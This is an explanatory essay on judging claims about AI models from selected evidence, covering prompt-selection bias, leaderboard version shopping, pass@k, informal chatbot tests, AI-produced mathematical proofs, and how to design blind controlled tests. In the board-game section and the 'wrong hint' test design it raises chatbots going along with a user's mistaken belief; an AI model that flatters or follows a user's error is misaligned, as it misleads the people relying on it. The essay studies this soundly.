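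Researchers do this too when they use language models to label large numbers of texts. They write several prompts, compare the results with a sample that people have labelled, and keep the best prompt. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that the winning score is too high, an effect known as the winner's curse. Suppose ten prompts are all truly 70% accurate and a researcher tests each on 100 texts. Their scores would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. If the prompts' errors were independent, the best of the ten would score 77% on average. In practice the prompts would share many errors, so the overestimate would be smaller. The guide recommends choosing the prompt on one set of texts and measuring its accuracy on another.

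*One prompt is not enough* (2026) found signs of this in published scores for embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare their meanings. For most models, the score in the public ranking was higher than the median score the researchers got from a range of plausible prompts. Developers may have reported the score from the prompt that worked best during development, without intending to mislead. Some may also have designed their models for a particular prompt, in which case the median of other people's prompts would be an unfairly low standard.

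The consequences are more serious when the labels feed into a statistical test. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social-science studies, using 18 models and several wordings of each prompt. They then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos expressed more right-wing economic positions than another's. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant one. Where there was a real effect, some combination could hide it in 98.1% of cases and reverse its direction in 68.3%.

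These figures show what a researcher could get by trying every combination and keeping the one they liked. They resemble pass@k, with a false result counted as the success. Baumann and colleagues also estimated the risk for a researcher who picks one sensible combination without looking at the outcome, which is closer to a single run. That researcher would reach a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses with the largest models and half with the smallest, most often by missing a real effect.

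The choice of prompt explained less than 1% of the variation in risk that the analysis could account for, which means only that no style of prompt was dependably safer than the rest. A change in wording can still flip a conclusion close to the threshold of significance, and a researcher who wants a particular result needs only one wording that gives it.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) tested whether such results survive a change of model in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*. They used two tasks in which they knew there was no effect to find. In one, models estimated how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. The true figure was presumably zero, because the reviews predated public chatbots. In the other, models judged which of two consecutive days in a person's food diary had fewer calories, which should have been the later day half the time. They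 tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on each of 20 models. In 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries, a combination that produced a false effect on one model did not produce one on the next model released.

They propose committing publicly to the whole procedure in advance, then running it on the first suitable model to appear afterwards, because nobody could have tuned the prompt for that model. They did this themselves, registering their plan on 25 March 2026, and the next eligible model was Grok 4.20. Six of seven combinations that had produced a false effect on the previous model did not produce one on Grok.

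The researchers set a low threshold for a false effect, only three percentage points above the true value. With 100 pairs of diary entries, a model that guessed at random would reach it about 31% of the time, so some of the effects that vanished were probably luck. The case for a fresh test is still as strong, because such a test is partly meant to remove lucky results. Repeating the original prompt on the original model would be a much weaker check because, as Thomas and colleagues point out, it may well give the same output again, even though the researcher chose that prompt for its output.

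### Private tests before a public ranking

Chatbot companies can choose among whole models. On the website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor types a prompt, receives replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses the votes to score and rank the models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that developers could test several versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. It reports 27 private versions from Meta on the main leaderboard in the period before the company released Llama 4 in April 2025.

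Each version's score depends partly on its quality and partly on which visitors happened to vote. The highest of several scores is therefore likely to be partly due to luck, even if all the versions are equally good. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site.

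In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena's operators disputed the size of the effect. They noted that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary statistical noise. This is true, but a developer who can keep the higher score benefits from that noise. They also objected to the paper's simulation, whose results depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions differed. They have a point, and the paper gives inconsistent figures for the simulated gain, about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 from 20 in another. LMArena put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 private versions and 3,000 votes, and said it would fade as new visitors voted.

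New votes remove the luck, because they come after the selection. They preserve any advantage from picking a truly better version, which is a problem only if people can't use that version. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. The team had used different models for different benchmarks, so the published scores did not all come from one model.

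The site still lets developers test several versions privately. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, limits the ranking to models that are publicly available or about to be. If a model collected its votes before release, its score is marked as preliminary until it receives enough new votes.

Outsiders seldom know how many versions of a model a company tried, and the number alone would not show how much luck inflated the best score. Versions of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so 27 of them offer fewer chances of a lucky score than 27 unrelated models would. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that 27 related versions would inflate the top score about as much as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are. They therefore work out how many hidden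 tries a published lead could survive, rather than guess how many there were.

On many rankings, the gap between neighbouring models is too small to show that the higher one is better, even if its developer tested only one version. Yang and Chen found this for 391 of the 394 neighbouring pairs they checked on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their scores on fixed sets of questions. In one of the other three pairs, the lead would no longer be enough evidence if the developer had picked the higher model as the best of three versions.

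### When trying again is legitimate

Retrying is a legitimate way to get work done. If a reliable checker can recognise a right answer, pass@k is the probability that a user with $k$ tries will get one. A programmer with a thorough set of automatic tests may not care that four attempts failed before the fifth passed. However, each attempt costs money, and retrying can't undo some mistakes, such as an agent sending the wrong email. A result obtained by retrying is a fair report on the model if it includes the number of tries.

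Adamczewski and Bloom show how to keep such a record. They chose 68 open conjectures from the Erdős collection and gave five AI systems one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and a program to check the proofs. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled 2 of the 68, and the other four systems settled none. Because of a pricing error, Astra's budget was nearly twice as large as intended. It also settled a third conjecture at a cost of $405, and the researchers left that one out of the score.

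They then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets, and reported these separately. Across all attempts, it settled 5 of the 68 conjectures at a total cost of over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the main test. It settled one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four. The remaining three took more luck or more money, with success in two of four attempts on one and one of three on each of the others. Another 56 conjectures had two to five completed attempts each, 172 in total, and none succeeded. These results show what one attempt achieves, what several achieve, and on which problems the extra attempts made a difference.

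Few checkers are as reliable as one for mathematical proofs, and small flaws in a checker matter more as the task gets harder. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 10% of the wrong ones, and the user keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer. If the model is right 30% of the time, 81% of the accepted answers will be right, but if it is right 2% of the time, only 17% will be, because there are many more wrong answers to let through.

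A patient without a diagnosis is even worse off. If she asked the 30% model about her symptoms five times, three or four of the replies would be wrong on average, and she would have no reliable way to tell which until a doctor or a blood test confirmed one.

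## What one success or one failure does prove

The best argument for informal tests is that one example can prove some claims, and anyone can look for one in an afternoon. Phoebe Tesoriere's case, in which genetic testing confirmed ChatGPT's suggestion, shows that a chatbot can find a diagnosis that doctors have missed.

| Claim about a certain kind of question | After one checked success | After one checked failure |
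|---|---|---|
| The chatbot can get one right | Proved | Still open |
| The chatbot usually gets them right | More likely, but still open | Less likely, but still open |
| The chatbot always gets them right | Still open | Disproved |

A model that is right 90% of the time still gets one question in ten wrong, so a single mistake can't refute the claim that it is usually right. The mistake is still evidence against that claim, because a model that is right only 30% of the time is seven times as likely to fail on one planned run. If a critic instead asks up to five times and posts the first mistake, the ratio falls to about 2.4 to 1, so a selected mistake, like a selected success, is weaker evidence. Even 100 correct answers in a row don't prove that a chatbot is always right, since a model with a 3% error rate will get 100 questions in a row right about one time in twenty.

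### Gwern's maxim

After OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, people began posting their conversations with it, much as they post chatbot screenshots now. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who published many experiments with the model, wrote that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". Sampling means running the model and reading its output. If the model gives a right answer that luck can't explain, it must contain what is needed to produce that answer. But a wrong answer may come from an unlucky draw, an unsuitable temperature setting or a badly written prompt. Gwern wanted to know whether any prompt worked, so the failure of one prompt was very weak evidence.

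The opening post of *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, an online discussion from the same year, describes people fooling themselves by retrying until a reply looked good, trimming off the dull end, and sharing only the interesting conversations. Someone replied that bad prompts and settings were a bigger problem. Picking the best replies can make a model that succeeds once in 100 tries look as if it always succeeds, but a bad prompt can make a model that would nearly always succeed fail nearly every time. Temperature zero can have the same effect when the most likely answer is wrong, as it was in the illness example.

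A more recent case supports Gwern's view of failures. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how Kevin Barreto and Liam Price started giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The model made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to word the prompt as if the problem were easier than it was. By 4 January they had a solution to Problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier solution. A tester who truthfully described the problem as unsolved might have tried a few times and concluded that the model couldn't solve it.

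The maxim is less helpful to anyone who wants to know what a model can't do. If the model's defenders can blame every failure on the prompt, no test can count against it. Failures under a range of sensible prompts should still lower our confidence that the model can do the task, and a prompt that works is no use to someone who can't find it. A long search for a better prompt also makes the tester more likely to give away the answer, because each rewording is another chance to include a hint.

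### Answers that luck could explain

A success proves something about the model only if the tester did not supply the answer and the model is unlikely to have produced it by chance. Suppose a program that cannot do arithmetic answers "What is six plus eight?" with a random whole number from 1 to 20. It has a 5% chance of being right on each run and a 40% chance of being right at least once in ten runs. In the illness example, the model given no hint named Lyme disease less often than random guessing would, so one such reply would not be evidence of medical knowledge.

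Luck is much less likely to explain a long correct answer than a short one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the chance of producing a particular passage of 100 tokens at random is one in $10^{500}$. There may be many acceptable ways to write a given proof, but far too few to make luck plausible.

An informal test shows how easily a lucky answer can be mistaken for knowledge. Someone writing as "rictic" had reported that GPT-3 could often tell meaningful questions from nonsense if the prompt told it to answer nonsense with "yo be real". Ernest Davis (2022), a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that the model was only separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. He rewrote the prompt to let the model also answer "I don't know", and tried about 25 questions. When he asked whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, the model replied "yo be real",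 although the question makes sense and the answer is no.

Davis also asked the model whether a solar eclipse would be visible in Buffalo on 8 April 2024, and it correctly said yes. When he asked about 7 April, it wrongly said yes again. The first answer alone would have made the model seem capable at astronomy, but the second removed that impression.

Davis's test was simple, but he printed every question he had asked with that prompt, including the ones GPT-3 answered well. He concluded that GPT-3 seemed to sort the questions better than chance but was certainly not reliable. Readers can check these modest claims against the full list.

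Gwern's word "knowledge" can also suggest more than a single success shows. If a model explained gravity well in one reply out of ten and wrote nonsense in the other nine, people would disagree about whether it understood gravity. But they would have to agree that it can produce a good explanation, and for many purposes that claim is enough.

### Two games that had not changed

Critics of chatbots also rely on single conversations. The economist Gary Smith, who has spent years debunking claims about AI, wrote about two conversations involving board games, which the statistician Andrew Gelman reprinted in a blog post, *Retroactively Validated Hype*.

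Abhijit Mahabal had the first conversation, with OpenAI's model o1. In chess, a knight normally starts next to each rook, with a bishop on the knight's other side. Mahabal described a version in which knights and bishops swap both places and moves. The piece next to the rook still moves like a knight, and only its name is different. The model replied that the new version added "a fresh layer of complexity".

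The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter suggested a further change, carving the knights to look like bishops and the bishops to look like knights. The game then looks and plays exactly like ordinary chess. After 28 seconds of processing, o1 produced a 1,406-word answer that missed this and recommended looking for new tactics.

Smith then tried something simpler, telling a chatbot about "90-degree tic-tac-toe", played on the usual three-by-three grid after a quarter turn to the right. The turn makes no difference, because the empty grid still looks the same. The chatbot replied that the gameplay might remain the same but that players could find the new perspective interesting. Smith asked whether it would be better to turn the grid right or left, and it gave considerations for each. When he asked which would be harder for expert players, it answered left.

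These conversations disprove any claim that the models always notice when a change makes no difference. Smith went further and concluded from his conversation that the chatbot clearly lacked the ability to picture the grid and see that turning it leaves it unchanged. One conversation is weak evidence that an ability is missing, and the chatbot's first reply even raised the possibility that nothing had changed.

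Smith's later questions were also leading. Asking which direction is harder for experts assumes that the direction matters, just as Lemoine's question to LaMDA assumed that it was sentient. Mahabal's request for strategy advice had the same problem. The model may have been unable to recognize that the games were the same, or it may have followed the user's apparent belief that they were different. A neutral question, such as whether the change affects how anyone should play, would have distinguished these two faults. Both matter to someone who wants a chatbot to catch their mistakes, but only the first would show a gap in the model's understanding of the game.

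Gelman compares the replies to the work of a student who doesn't know how to answer an essay question and fills the page with plausible waffle, with no real thinking in it, although the student is capable of it. He wonders whether the chatbot would have done better if someone had told it to focus, because the pieces were only being relabelled. That might have helped, but the prompt gives away the answer.

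### What readers found with newer models

Some of Gelman's readers tried the same puzzles on later models. One reported that GPT-5.2, with reasoning switched on, spotted the chess trick immediately. Another said the fast default version of Gemini 3 "failed miserably". That reader then asked for the exercise to be repeated with the slower reasoning version, which identified the mistake. If this happened in the same conversation, the request to repeat may have been a hint. A third reader gave the tic-tac-toe puzzle to Gemini 3 Pro, which answered that turning the grid once before the game changes nothing, while turning it after every move would make a different and more complicated game.

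These retests are also informal, with one conversation each. They show that some newer models can give the right answer, but not how often. The second reader also noticed that everyone in the discussion had found the puzzles on the internet, where the chatbots could find them too. A model may have processed Smith's article during training, or it may search for the key words and read the explanation before it replies. Publishing a failure with its solution therefore spoils the puzzle for later tests, because a right answer may come from the published solution.

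A new puzzle with the same logic would get around this. For instance, someone could swap the names, places and moves of the rook and the queen, which leaves the game unchanged. But a model trained on published trick questions might habitually answer that nothing has changed, so the test also needs a puzzle in which something has. Swapping the two pieces' places but not their moves would work, because that makes a different game. A model that answers both correctly has done more than recognise the style of the question. Similarly, GPT-3's answer for 8 April would have been more impressive if it had also answered correctly for 7 April.

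Failure demonstrations also go out of date. Gelman's title refers to a pattern in which a company claims that its AI can do something, critics show that it can't, and a year later it can, or nearly. He expects developers to respond to published failures with general improvements as well as patches for particular questions. Some of his readers doubted that, and a few retests can't settle it. Either way, Mahabal's conversation is still good evidence about o1 but poor evidence about later models, so people who cite it should name the model.

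### Proofs that nobody had

Open mathematics problems avoid many of these difficulties. If nobody knows the solution, the tester can't include it in the prompt, and the model can't have memorised it. A proof is also too long to guess, and other people can check it.

In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model produced a counterexample to Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns points in a plane. According to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture, and nine leading ones confirmed and discussed the result in a companion paper. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended it without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics* if a human had submitted it. Because the conjecture is an "always" claim, one counterexample was enough to disprove it, and also to prove that an AI system could settle a historically important problem.

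The number of earlier attempts makes no difference to either conclusion, provided the checking is reliable. Whether each step of a proof follows from the ones before depends only on what is on the page, so a good proof would be just as valid if the model had first written 10,000 bad ones. Drug trials are different, because researchers who test twenty useless drugs at the usual 5% threshold should expect one to look effective by chance.

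For many recent results, the checker is Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the original problem, but this is often much easier than following the proof. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a 199-page paper by an OpenAI model about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the spacing of the primes. The model proved that the function has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had never been able to rule them out. The Lean version of the theorem takes nine lines and uses a standard definition of the function, so a specialist can read it in minutes.

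Six weeks later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) writes that "once a theorem is proven it stays proven". A chatbot's score on a set of questions, by contrast, may change when the company updates the model.

### What the proof says about the model

A valid proof shows that the theorem is true, but it may show less about who or what found it. Barreto and Price learned this before their success with Problem 728. On Christmas morning in 2025, Barreto posted a proof of Problem 333 and wrote that he believed it was the first Erdős problem a language model had solved entirely by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. The solution could have been in the model's training data, so the proof was no longer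 good evidence that the model could solve a new problem. Barreto admitted the mistake and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more carefully.

Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems to "solved" status since October, mostly through a powerful kind of literature search. One example proves that a chatbot can find a forgotten proof, which is useful but is a different ability from inventing one.

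A person may also have done part of the work. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes how Ernest Ryu, then at UCLA, used ChatGPT to settle a question about a method that Yurii Nesterov introduced in 1983. The method searches for the lowest point of a function, and nobody had been able to prove that it always settles at one. ChatGPT kept producing incorrect proofs, but some of the steps before the errors were correct and looked useful. Ryu checked each attempt, kept the good parts and put them into a new prompt. He had a proof for a simplified version after about 12 hours of work over three days, and the full result a few days later.

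This resembles the steering that Kambhampati warned about, though Ryu did not know the answer. He could judge each step as an expert, but he couldn't guide the model towards a proof he had already seen. He was open about his own part in the work. His success proves that a specialist working with ChatGPT could solve the problem. It doesn't show whether ChatGPT could have solved it alone, or with a user who couldn't judge the steps.

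OpenAI's later results may have involved less of this kind of help. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), the company says that a single agent, given a single prompt, produced almost all the proofs it released in October 2026. But Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of them, so readers can't check the other prompts for hints.

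### Counting the failures

A list of proofs can't provide a success rate, because it leaves out the failed attempts. In January 2026, Tao drew attention to the database of attempts on Erdős problems, which showed a success rate of one or two percent. He added that the successes were overwhelmingly among the easier problems, and he did not think a typical Erdős problem was yet within reach. Quanta Magazine reports that elsewhere he described the models' record as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

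Tao had already helped produce a record that included the failures. In 2025 he and three colleagues tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that writes programs and gradually improves them, on 67 problems. It slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of them, matched it for 36 and fell short on the other eight.

OpenAI at first disclosed less. In August 2026, its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results", with Lean proofs and an estimate of what the successful searches would cost. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out that the company did not say how many problems it had spent the same amount on without finding a solution. The ten proofs are valid without that number, but readers couldn't work out how likely the model was to solve an eleventh problem.

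*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, published on 29 September 2026, recommends that a laboratory releasing many results at once say how many comparable problems its models tried and failed to solve, and how it chose the problems. The recommendations came from an independent advisory group that had received more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians. A week after publication, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems and disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems.

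That disclosure lets readers estimate a success rate, which depends on what counts as a success. The 372 problems with some reported progress are about 9% of the 4,000. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of the total. Another 27% are special cases. Complete Lean proofs came with 42% of the 372, which is about 156 problems, or 4% of the total. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at this level. These rates are per problem, so if the model had several tries at some problems, its success rate per try was lower.

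Several other counts exist, and together they show how little a bare percentage means:

| System and date | Problems tried | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 67 from several fields | 23 best known results improved | 34% |
| Gemini, January 2026 | 700 Erdős problems | 4 new solutions | 0.6% |
| A Google DeepMind agent, May 2026 | 353 Erdős problems | 9 solutions | 2.5% |
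| OpenAI's internal model, October 2026 | About 4,000 open problems | About 234 full solutions | 6% |

The two Erdős figures come from Quanta Magazine, which also reports that the Gemini project found forgotten solutions to nine more problems. AlphaEvolve has the highest percentage because a small improvement on a known result counted as a success, while the other systems had to settle an open question. The May team considered only problems that someone had already written in formal logic, which may have made its set easier or harder than the full list.

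Even similar success rates can reflect very different abilities. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on two of the 68 conjectures in Adamczewski and Bloom's test, or 3%, only slightly above the rate in the January database. But according to Epoch AI, the research group that runs the test, Bloom had picked those 68 to represent the most difficult and interesting Erdős problems still open. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five problems of that calibre. Astra therefore did far better than the January models.

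djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the six months to December 2026. That was more than the total for 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. Dozens of the recent solutions to open problems came from AI systems or from people who relied heavily on them. Selective reporting can't explain the jump, because the ranking depends on mentions and not on what AI has solved, so no company could have chosen the list to flatter its model.

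The figure of 32 out of 100 counts every problem that somebody solved, with any system and after any number of attempts, so it still isn't a 32% chance of success. Famous problems attract many attempts, which makes the figure closer to pass@k with a very large and unknown $k$. Someone who gives one of the remaining problems to a chatbot should expect a much lower chance of success. But the solved problems do show, many times over, that AI can help to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, and the failures don't refute that.

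### When the complaints were right

Users' reports of failure can also be right when a company's own tests find nothing. In early August 2025, some people began to complain that Claude's replies were getting worse. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the normal variation in user feedback, according to its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). The complaints became more frequent and persistent in late August, so the company investigated and found three separate faults in the systems that run its models.

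The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes three bugs. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, another put odd characters or broken code into replies, and the third made the system select poorer output more often than it should have. Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problems. Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues* reports that the misrouting affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August.

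A calculation with invented failure rates shows why one person could hardly have detected this. Suppose Claude normally gives a bad reply to 10% of requests, and a fault raises this to 40% for the 16% of requests it affects. The overall share of bad replies is then

$$0.84 \times 0.10 + 0.16 \times 0.40 = 0.148$$

Someone who sends 20 requests should expect about two bad replies normally and three with the fault, and chance often produces a difference that small. Across 10,000 requests, the expected totals are about 1,000 and 1,480, a difference too large to be chance. A single complaint was therefore weak evidence that anything had changed, but a sustained rise in complaints was much stronger evidence. Complaints are a crude measure because people also complain more when they see others complaining, but the rise was a good reason to investigate.

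Something similar happened in 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that at first neither staff use nor the company's evaluations reproduced the problems users reported. Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints. In April Anthropic confirmed that three changes had made the product worse.

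The first was a deliberate compromise. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium to shorten users' waits. Its tests had shown only a slight loss of quality, but users found the tool less intelligent, and it reversed the change on 7 April.

The second was a bug that appeared only in conversations left idle for more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once, when the user came back, but it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, so Claude continued to act without a record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. To users, Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and two unrelated experiments inside the company made it harder to reproduce. A programmer who returns to a conversation after lunch could run into it every day, but a tester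 who opens a fresh conversation for each question would never see it.

The third change was an instruction to keep the text between actions to 25 words and most final replies to 100. Anthropic had tested it internally for several weeks and found no loss of quality. After the complaints, it ran broader evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop for two of its models.

In both years users were right that something was wrong, but not necessarily about the cause. In the 2025 account Anthropic said that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and blamed the faults alone. We have only the company's word for this, and the change to the default reasoning the following March shows that it does sometimes trade quality for speed. The two cases also don't show how often such complaints are justified, because a company that finds a fault may publish an explanation but is unlikely to write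 a long report about a month in which users complained and the model was fine.

Anthropic says that specific reports sent through the product, and posted examples that others could reproduce, allowed it to find and fix the faults. Engineers can run such an example with and without a suspected change. They tested the instructions to Claude Code this way, removing lines one at a time to measure the effect of each.

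## How to run a controlled test, and what such tests have shown

The woman with Lyme disease could have tested her chatbot by changing one thing at a time, much as Anthropic's engineers did when they tested their instructions. But she would have needed many more patients and someone else to type the questions.

### Turning the screenshot into a test

Her caption said that the chatbot had worked out the illness. A tester has to replace this with a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "Given only a patient's own description of the symptoms, the chatbot names the right illness as the most likely one in its first reply, in at least 80% of cases." The tester then can't count it as a success if the chatbot gets the answer right only on another try, or lists fifteen illnesses with the right one somewhere among them.

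The patients have to come from a defined set. Suppose a clinic has records of 1,000 adults who came in over the past two years with fever, tiredness or sore joints, and whose illness a laboratory test later confirmed. With the patients' permission, the tester removes the names and draws 200 records at random, because picking cases by hand would favour striking ones. The set excludes children and patients whose illness was never identified, so the result can't show how well the chatbot would do with them. Leaving out the unidentified illnesses probably makes the test easier than ordinary practice.

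A case description can give away the answer too. A doctor who knows that a patient turned out to have Lyme disease may mention a walk in the woods and leave out a cough. It is safer to use what patients said at the first appointment, before anyone had made a diagnosis.

Before the first run, the tester writes down the exact wording of the question, the model and its settings, whether web search is on, the number of runs per patient and the scoring rules. The rules cover how to score unclear cases, such as an answer of "Lyme disease or lupus", a refusal or a reply that never loads. A rehearsal on ten spare patients will turn up most such cases, and the tester then leaves those ten out of the results. Researchers often post such a plan publicly before they start, which they call preregistration. They can still depart from it, but readers can see that they did.

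Whoever types the questions should not know the diagnoses. A simple program can do the typing even better. Each patient's case goes into a new chat with memory switched off. The asker sends no follow-ups, or sends the same one after every reply, right or wrong.

Each description goes to the chatbot in three versions, which researchers call the arms of the test:

| Arm | What the chatbot receives | What the score measures |
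|---|---|---|
| No hint | The patient's description | What the chatbot can do from the symptoms |
| Right hint | The same, plus "My doctor thinks it's" and the confirmed illness | How good answer-feeding can make it look |
| Wrong hint | The same, plus "My doctor thinks it's" and a different illness | How far a mistaken user can mislead it |

Only the version of the question without a hint tests the claim. The other two versions, which name an illness, measure how much a hint could have distorted the original screenshot. The versions differ by only one sentence, so the one without a hint is a matched control for the other two. A doctor chooses plausible wrong illnesses in advance and adds all the hints to the questions, so the asker sees an illness named but can't tell whether it is the right one.

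The tester keeps all 600 replies. The graders should also be blind to which arm a reply came from. A reply that begins "Your doctor's suggestion makes sense" would reveal the arm, so an assistant can copy out the illness that each reply ranks first and shuffle the list before the graders see it.

The score then needs a baseline. If 45% of the clinic's patients had glandular fever, a program that always answered "glandular fever" would score 45%. It is more useful to compare the program with doctors who receive the same 200 descriptions, or with members of the public who have a search engine and a time limit. The comparison with doctors would still be a little unfair to them, because they normally examine their patients and order blood tests.

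### How many questions are enough

Ten right answers out of ten look like proof of near-perfection, but a chatbot with a true accuracy of 69% would manage this about once in 40 tests. To find that figure, solve

$$p^{10} = 0.025, \qquad p = 0.025^{1/10} \approx 0.69$$

Statisticians describe the result by saying that the exact two-sided 95% interval runs from 69% to 100%. The interval contains the true accuracies that are reasonably compatible with the result, and the method that produces it captures the truth at least 95% of the time. Here are the intervals for some other results:

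| Result | 95% interval for the true accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 right out of 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
| 8 out of 10 | 44% to 97% |
| 10 out of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 80 out of 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 160 out of 200 | 74% to 85% |

Comparing two chatbots takes more questions than most people expect. Suppose one is right 80% of the time and the other 90%. The usual formula for the number of questions that each must answer is

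$$n \approx (1.96+0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = 7.85 \times \frac{0.16+0.09}{0.01} \approx 196$$

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of finding the difference if it is real. With these values, the tester needs about 200 questions per system. With 20 each, the chance of finding the difference is about one in seven. Telling 85% from 90% takes nearly 700 questions per system, while telling 30% from 90% takes about a dozen.

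The formula assumes that each chatbot gets its own questions. If both answer the same ones, the tester often needs fewer, because only the questions that one chatbot gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. Suppose only the better chatbot is right on 12% of the questions, and only the weaker one is right on 2%. The gap in accuracy is still ten points, but about 110 questions are enough.

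### Why repeating a question is no substitute for a new one

Asking a chatbot the same question 200 times, instead of 200 different questions, measures its accuracy on that question very well but gives almost no information about its accuracy on others.

Milletarì and Kundu show why by splitting the variance of a score, which is the square of its standard deviation, into two terms. For $M$ questions with $N$ runs of each,

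$$\text{Var(score)} = \frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{\overline{p(1-p)}}{MN}$$

Here $p$ is the chatbot's chance of getting a particular question right. In the first term, $\tau^2$ measures how much that chance differs from question to question. The second term comes from random variation between runs of the same question, and the bar stands for an average over all the questions the tester might have drawn. More runs per question shrink only the second term, so the tester has to add questions to shrink the first.

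Suppose a chatbot is right 70% of the time on average, and its chance of success varies between questions with a standard deviation of 30 points. Then $\tau^2$ is 0.09 and the average of $p(1-p)$ is 0.12. A tester who can afford 200 replies could spend them in several ways:

| How the tester spends 200 replies | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|
| 1 question, 200 runs | 30 points |
| 10 questions, 20 runs each | 10 points |
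| 100 questions, 2 runs each | 4 points |
| 200 questions, 1 run each | 3 points |

With ten questions, even an unlimited number of runs would leave a standard deviation of 9.5 points.

The first term disappears if the tester cares only about the questions in the test. Milletarì and Kundu point out that repeated runs can then make the estimate as precise as the tester wants. But people who post a chatbot's score nearly always intend it as evidence about other questions too. The formula is also based on questions drawn at random, and extra runs cannot correct for an unrepresentative set.

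Asking the same question several times is still useful. *Beyond the Singular* (Zhang, Cai and Chen, 2025) shows that collecting several replies per question makes a benchmark score more accurate and reveals which questions are hard for the model. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend running each task several times to measure a small improvement, with a power calculation to decide how many runs to do. Repetition also helps when new questions are very hard to get, as in research mathematics.

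### First Proof's first batch

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Proof* that they had already solved every one, in about five pages or less, but had never put the answers online or mentioned them in a talk. They posted the answers in encrypted form and released them on 13 February, about a week after the questions. They note that a typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable questions a year.

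In their own preliminary tests, the mathematicians gave GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think one attempt at each question they tested. The models struggled with many of the questions. The mathematicians expected more interaction to produce better answers, but they chose not to steer the models or even rerun a question.

Then they let anybody try, by any method, and asked participants to share complete transcripts. They had no formal grading scheme and said the questions were not yet a benchmark. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, later put the combined result at around six to eight of the ten questions, as Johnson reported in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026). According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, some solutions were almost impossible to check, and it was sometimes hard to tell how much of the work the AI had done without a mathematician's coaching.

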